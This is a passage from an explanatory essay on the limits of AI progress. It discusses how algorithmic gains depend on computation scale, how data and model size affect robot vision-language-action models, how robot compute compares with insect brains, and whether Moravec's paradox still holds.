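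AI that helps with research also uses computation. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computation to keep the best agents for three months. Companies are now using computation to find better algorithms, which makes it harder to say whether computation or algorithms are the limit.

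### Algorithms that need scale

Computation and algorithms are also hard to separate because the gain from a better algorithm may depend on how much computation is used. Calling an algorithm "ten times more efficient" suggests that it saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by treating the gain as a function of computation, f(C). If the old algorithm needs C FLOP to reach a certain performance, the new one needs C ÷ f(C).

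The gain grows with scale if the new algorithm makes better use of each extra FLOP. For illustration, suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to C^−0.07 with the old algorithm and C^−0.10 with the new one. The computation the new algorithm needs for the same error is then proportional to C^0.7, so:

f(C) is proportional to C ÷ C^0.7 = C^0.3

Every thousandfold increase in computation makes the gain about eight times larger, even if nobody invents anything.

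Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older type that it replaced. They trained small versions of both, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. By contrast, removing later improvements to the Transformer increased the computation needed by about the same factor at every scale they tested. For most of these improvements, that factor was less than two.

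They then extrapolated to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The top two rows depend on scale and make up 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms. For someone with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period might have given about a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold improvement attributed to ten years of better hardware.

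The experiments used models that would now count as tiny, so the results have to be extrapolated a long way. Few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. An earlier estimate put total progress between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and everything else developers have introduced since 2023.

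We can correctly measure different rates of progress for the same models, depending on which old algorithm we compare them with. Many recent models use only part of the network for each token, which makes them about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. If a company builds ever larger models of this kind, their advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about a factor of two.

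If the result holds, some of the rapid algorithmic progress that Cotra's forecast missed came from larger training runs. It would also weaken the idea that researchers could keep improving AI at the same rate if computation stopped growing. They might not recognise a good algorithm, because its advantage could be too small to notice in a test that uses little computation.

### What happens when robots get more data?

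A robot can't learn its movements from text, so robotics offers a different test. Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the shoes away" and produces movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes one that Xiaomi trained on over 100,000 hours of recordings of people doing everyday tasks with handheld grippers in homes, shops, offices and factories. Xiaomi used about 10,000 more hours, mostly from real robots, to teach the model to control a robot's body and follow instructions.

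Xiaomi also tested the effects of data and model size separately, using about 20,000 of the hours. It gave the robots four household jobs, including tidying shoes and packing a bag. The training data included these jobs, but not the rooms or the particular objects.

| Parameters | Hours of handheld recordings | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion | None | 26 per cent |
| 5.1 billion | 2,500 | 53 per cent |
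| 5.1 billion | 10,000 | 69 per cent |
| 5.1 billion | 20,000 | 75 per cent |
| 2.6 billion | 20,000 | 61 per cent |
| 10.5 billion | 20,000 | 79 per cent |

The clearest evidence that data can be the limit came during training. With 2,500 or 5,000 hours of recordings, the model's errors on new examples fell at first and then rose, because it was learning details of its training examples that don't apply elsewhere (overfitting). Further training used more computation and made the model worse. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the errors kept falling.

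Xiaomi concluded that the volume of data was the "primary bottleneck", because adding data reduced the errors more than enlarging the model did. The success rates support this less clearly. Increasing the data from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, which is three doublings, added 22 percentage points, or about seven per doubling. Enlarging the model from 2.6 billion to 10.5 billion parameters, which is two doublings, added 18 points, or nine per doubling. Four tasks are too few to say which helps more, but a larger model was still clearly useful at 20,000 hours.

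Other projects have found gains from both. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on first-person videos of people using their hands. As the amount of video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, a robot's average task score rose from 0.30 to 0.71, with no sign of levelling off. *Physical AI* describes results from the company Generalist AI, which used more than 270,000 hours of recordings. The company found that errors fell predictably with more data, but that small models stopped improving. These results come from a company blog and were not peer reviewed.

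*RoboJEPA* (2026) provides the best support for the view that computation limits autonomous machines. It tests world models of the kind LeCun recommends, with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters. Only the part that predicts what happens next grew, while the part that turns images into an abstract summary stayed the same. Predictions improved steadily with training computation, both on recordings of real robots and in simulation. Larger models also tended to be better at controlling a real robot to grasp, lift and move objects. So an algorithm meant to overcome the weaknesses of language models also benefits from more computation.

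An hour of robot data can be much less useful than it seems. *Physical AI* explains that one moment in a recording is very like the next, so much of the data is effectively repeated. *Teach and Grow* (2026) reports that new objects and surroundings often improve a robot more than further examples of the same situation. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that models did badly under different lighting and camera angles unless their training images included such changes.

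The need for variety doesn't fully explain why robots learn so slowly. A child who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 58,000 waking hours by the age of ten. Xiaomi's full set of recordings is longer than that and covers far more places than most children ever visit. Generalist AI's is more than four times as long. The girl who learned to catch a ball had fewer hours of experience, which supports the view that robots need better learning algorithms, or something like the knowledge that animals inherit. But her experience was richer, because she could feel what she touched, choose what to try next and see the result, while the robot models learn mostly from recordings of what someone else did.

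Robots are still unreliable outside the tasks they have been trained on. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tests, Xiaomi's model outperformed every model it was compared with, but it succeeded only 14 per cent of the time overall and 4 per cent on open-ended instructions. It also did poorly on tasks that require memory, partly because it acts only on its current observations, a design flaw that a faster chip wouldn't fix.

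### Robots that out-compute a bee

The running cost of these models is already far above the estimates for insects. A model uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, so Xiaomi's largest needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for a single token. That is more than a bee's brain performs in a second on Shor's central estimate. Camera images take many tokens. If each look at the scene takes 500 and the robot looks once a second:

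2 × 10¹⁰ × 500 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

This is about 800 times the central estimate for the bee, nine times the highest estimate for the bee, and more than the estimate for a mouse. A Jetson Thor could in principle supply it, since its peak performance is 200 times higher.

Yet no robot can look after itself as a bee does, finding food in changing surroundings and returning home day after day. A lack of run-time computation therefore isn't what keeps robots from matching an insect. The Delft drones find their way home with far less computation, using a strategy adapted from insects.

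The comparison is weaker evidence about human skills. If a human brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a Thor at its peak is fast enough to match it, but if the brain needs as much as the top of Carlsmith's range, a Thor is 50 times too slow. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed for training. Robot models are much smaller than the largest language models, and companies might find that far larger ones work better once they have the data to train them.

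### Is Moravec's paradox still true?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been improving animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so reasoning seems difficult to us mainly because we aren't very good at it.

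The contrast he noticed is still there. An agent can complete a programming task that takes a person hours, while a robot model fails at simple jobs in an unfamiliar room about one time in five. But the reason may have changed. In 1988 a robot's computer was far too slow to process its camera images. Today's robots have enough computation to match an insect, so slow hardware can no longer fully explain the contrast.

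A long evolutionary history doesn't reliably make a skill hard for machines either. Running is an ancient skill, yet artificial networks have learned to make a simulated cheetah run, because a simulator can easily score millions of attempts. Judging a philosophical argument is a recent and abstract skill, and METR found that models still do it worse than people. Machines seem to learn a skill most easily when they have plenty of examples and a quick test of success. Programming offers both, but handling objects doesn't, because nobody wrote down how to do it and a robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake and quickly try again.

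Evolution is still part of this explanation, because it gave people circuits that let them handle objects without conscious thought. Robots have so far improved as companies collected more examples, and this should continue if missing examples are the main obstacle. If robots also need something like an animal's inherited circuits, their improvement should level off well short of what animals can do.

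Current experiments can't distinguish between these because they measure only some of what an animal does. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that coping with new situations and making very precise movements are largely separate abilities, so a robot can improve at one without improving at the other. *Teach and Grow* notes that robot scaling studies mostly measure how performance improves with training before use or extra computation during a task. They don't measure how well a robot keeps learning while in use, as a bee does each time it visits a new patch of flowers.
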